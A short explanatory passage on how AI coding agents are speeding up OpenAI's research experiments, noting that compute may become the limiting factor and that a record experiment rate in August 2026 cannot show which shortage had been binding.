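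OpenAI warns that as agents remove other obstacles, the supply of computing may increasingly determine how fast experiments can run, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. So far, the number of experiments per active experimenter has kept rising, and it reached a record in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). But researchers had both more agents and more computing by then, so the record doesn't show which shortage had been holding them back.
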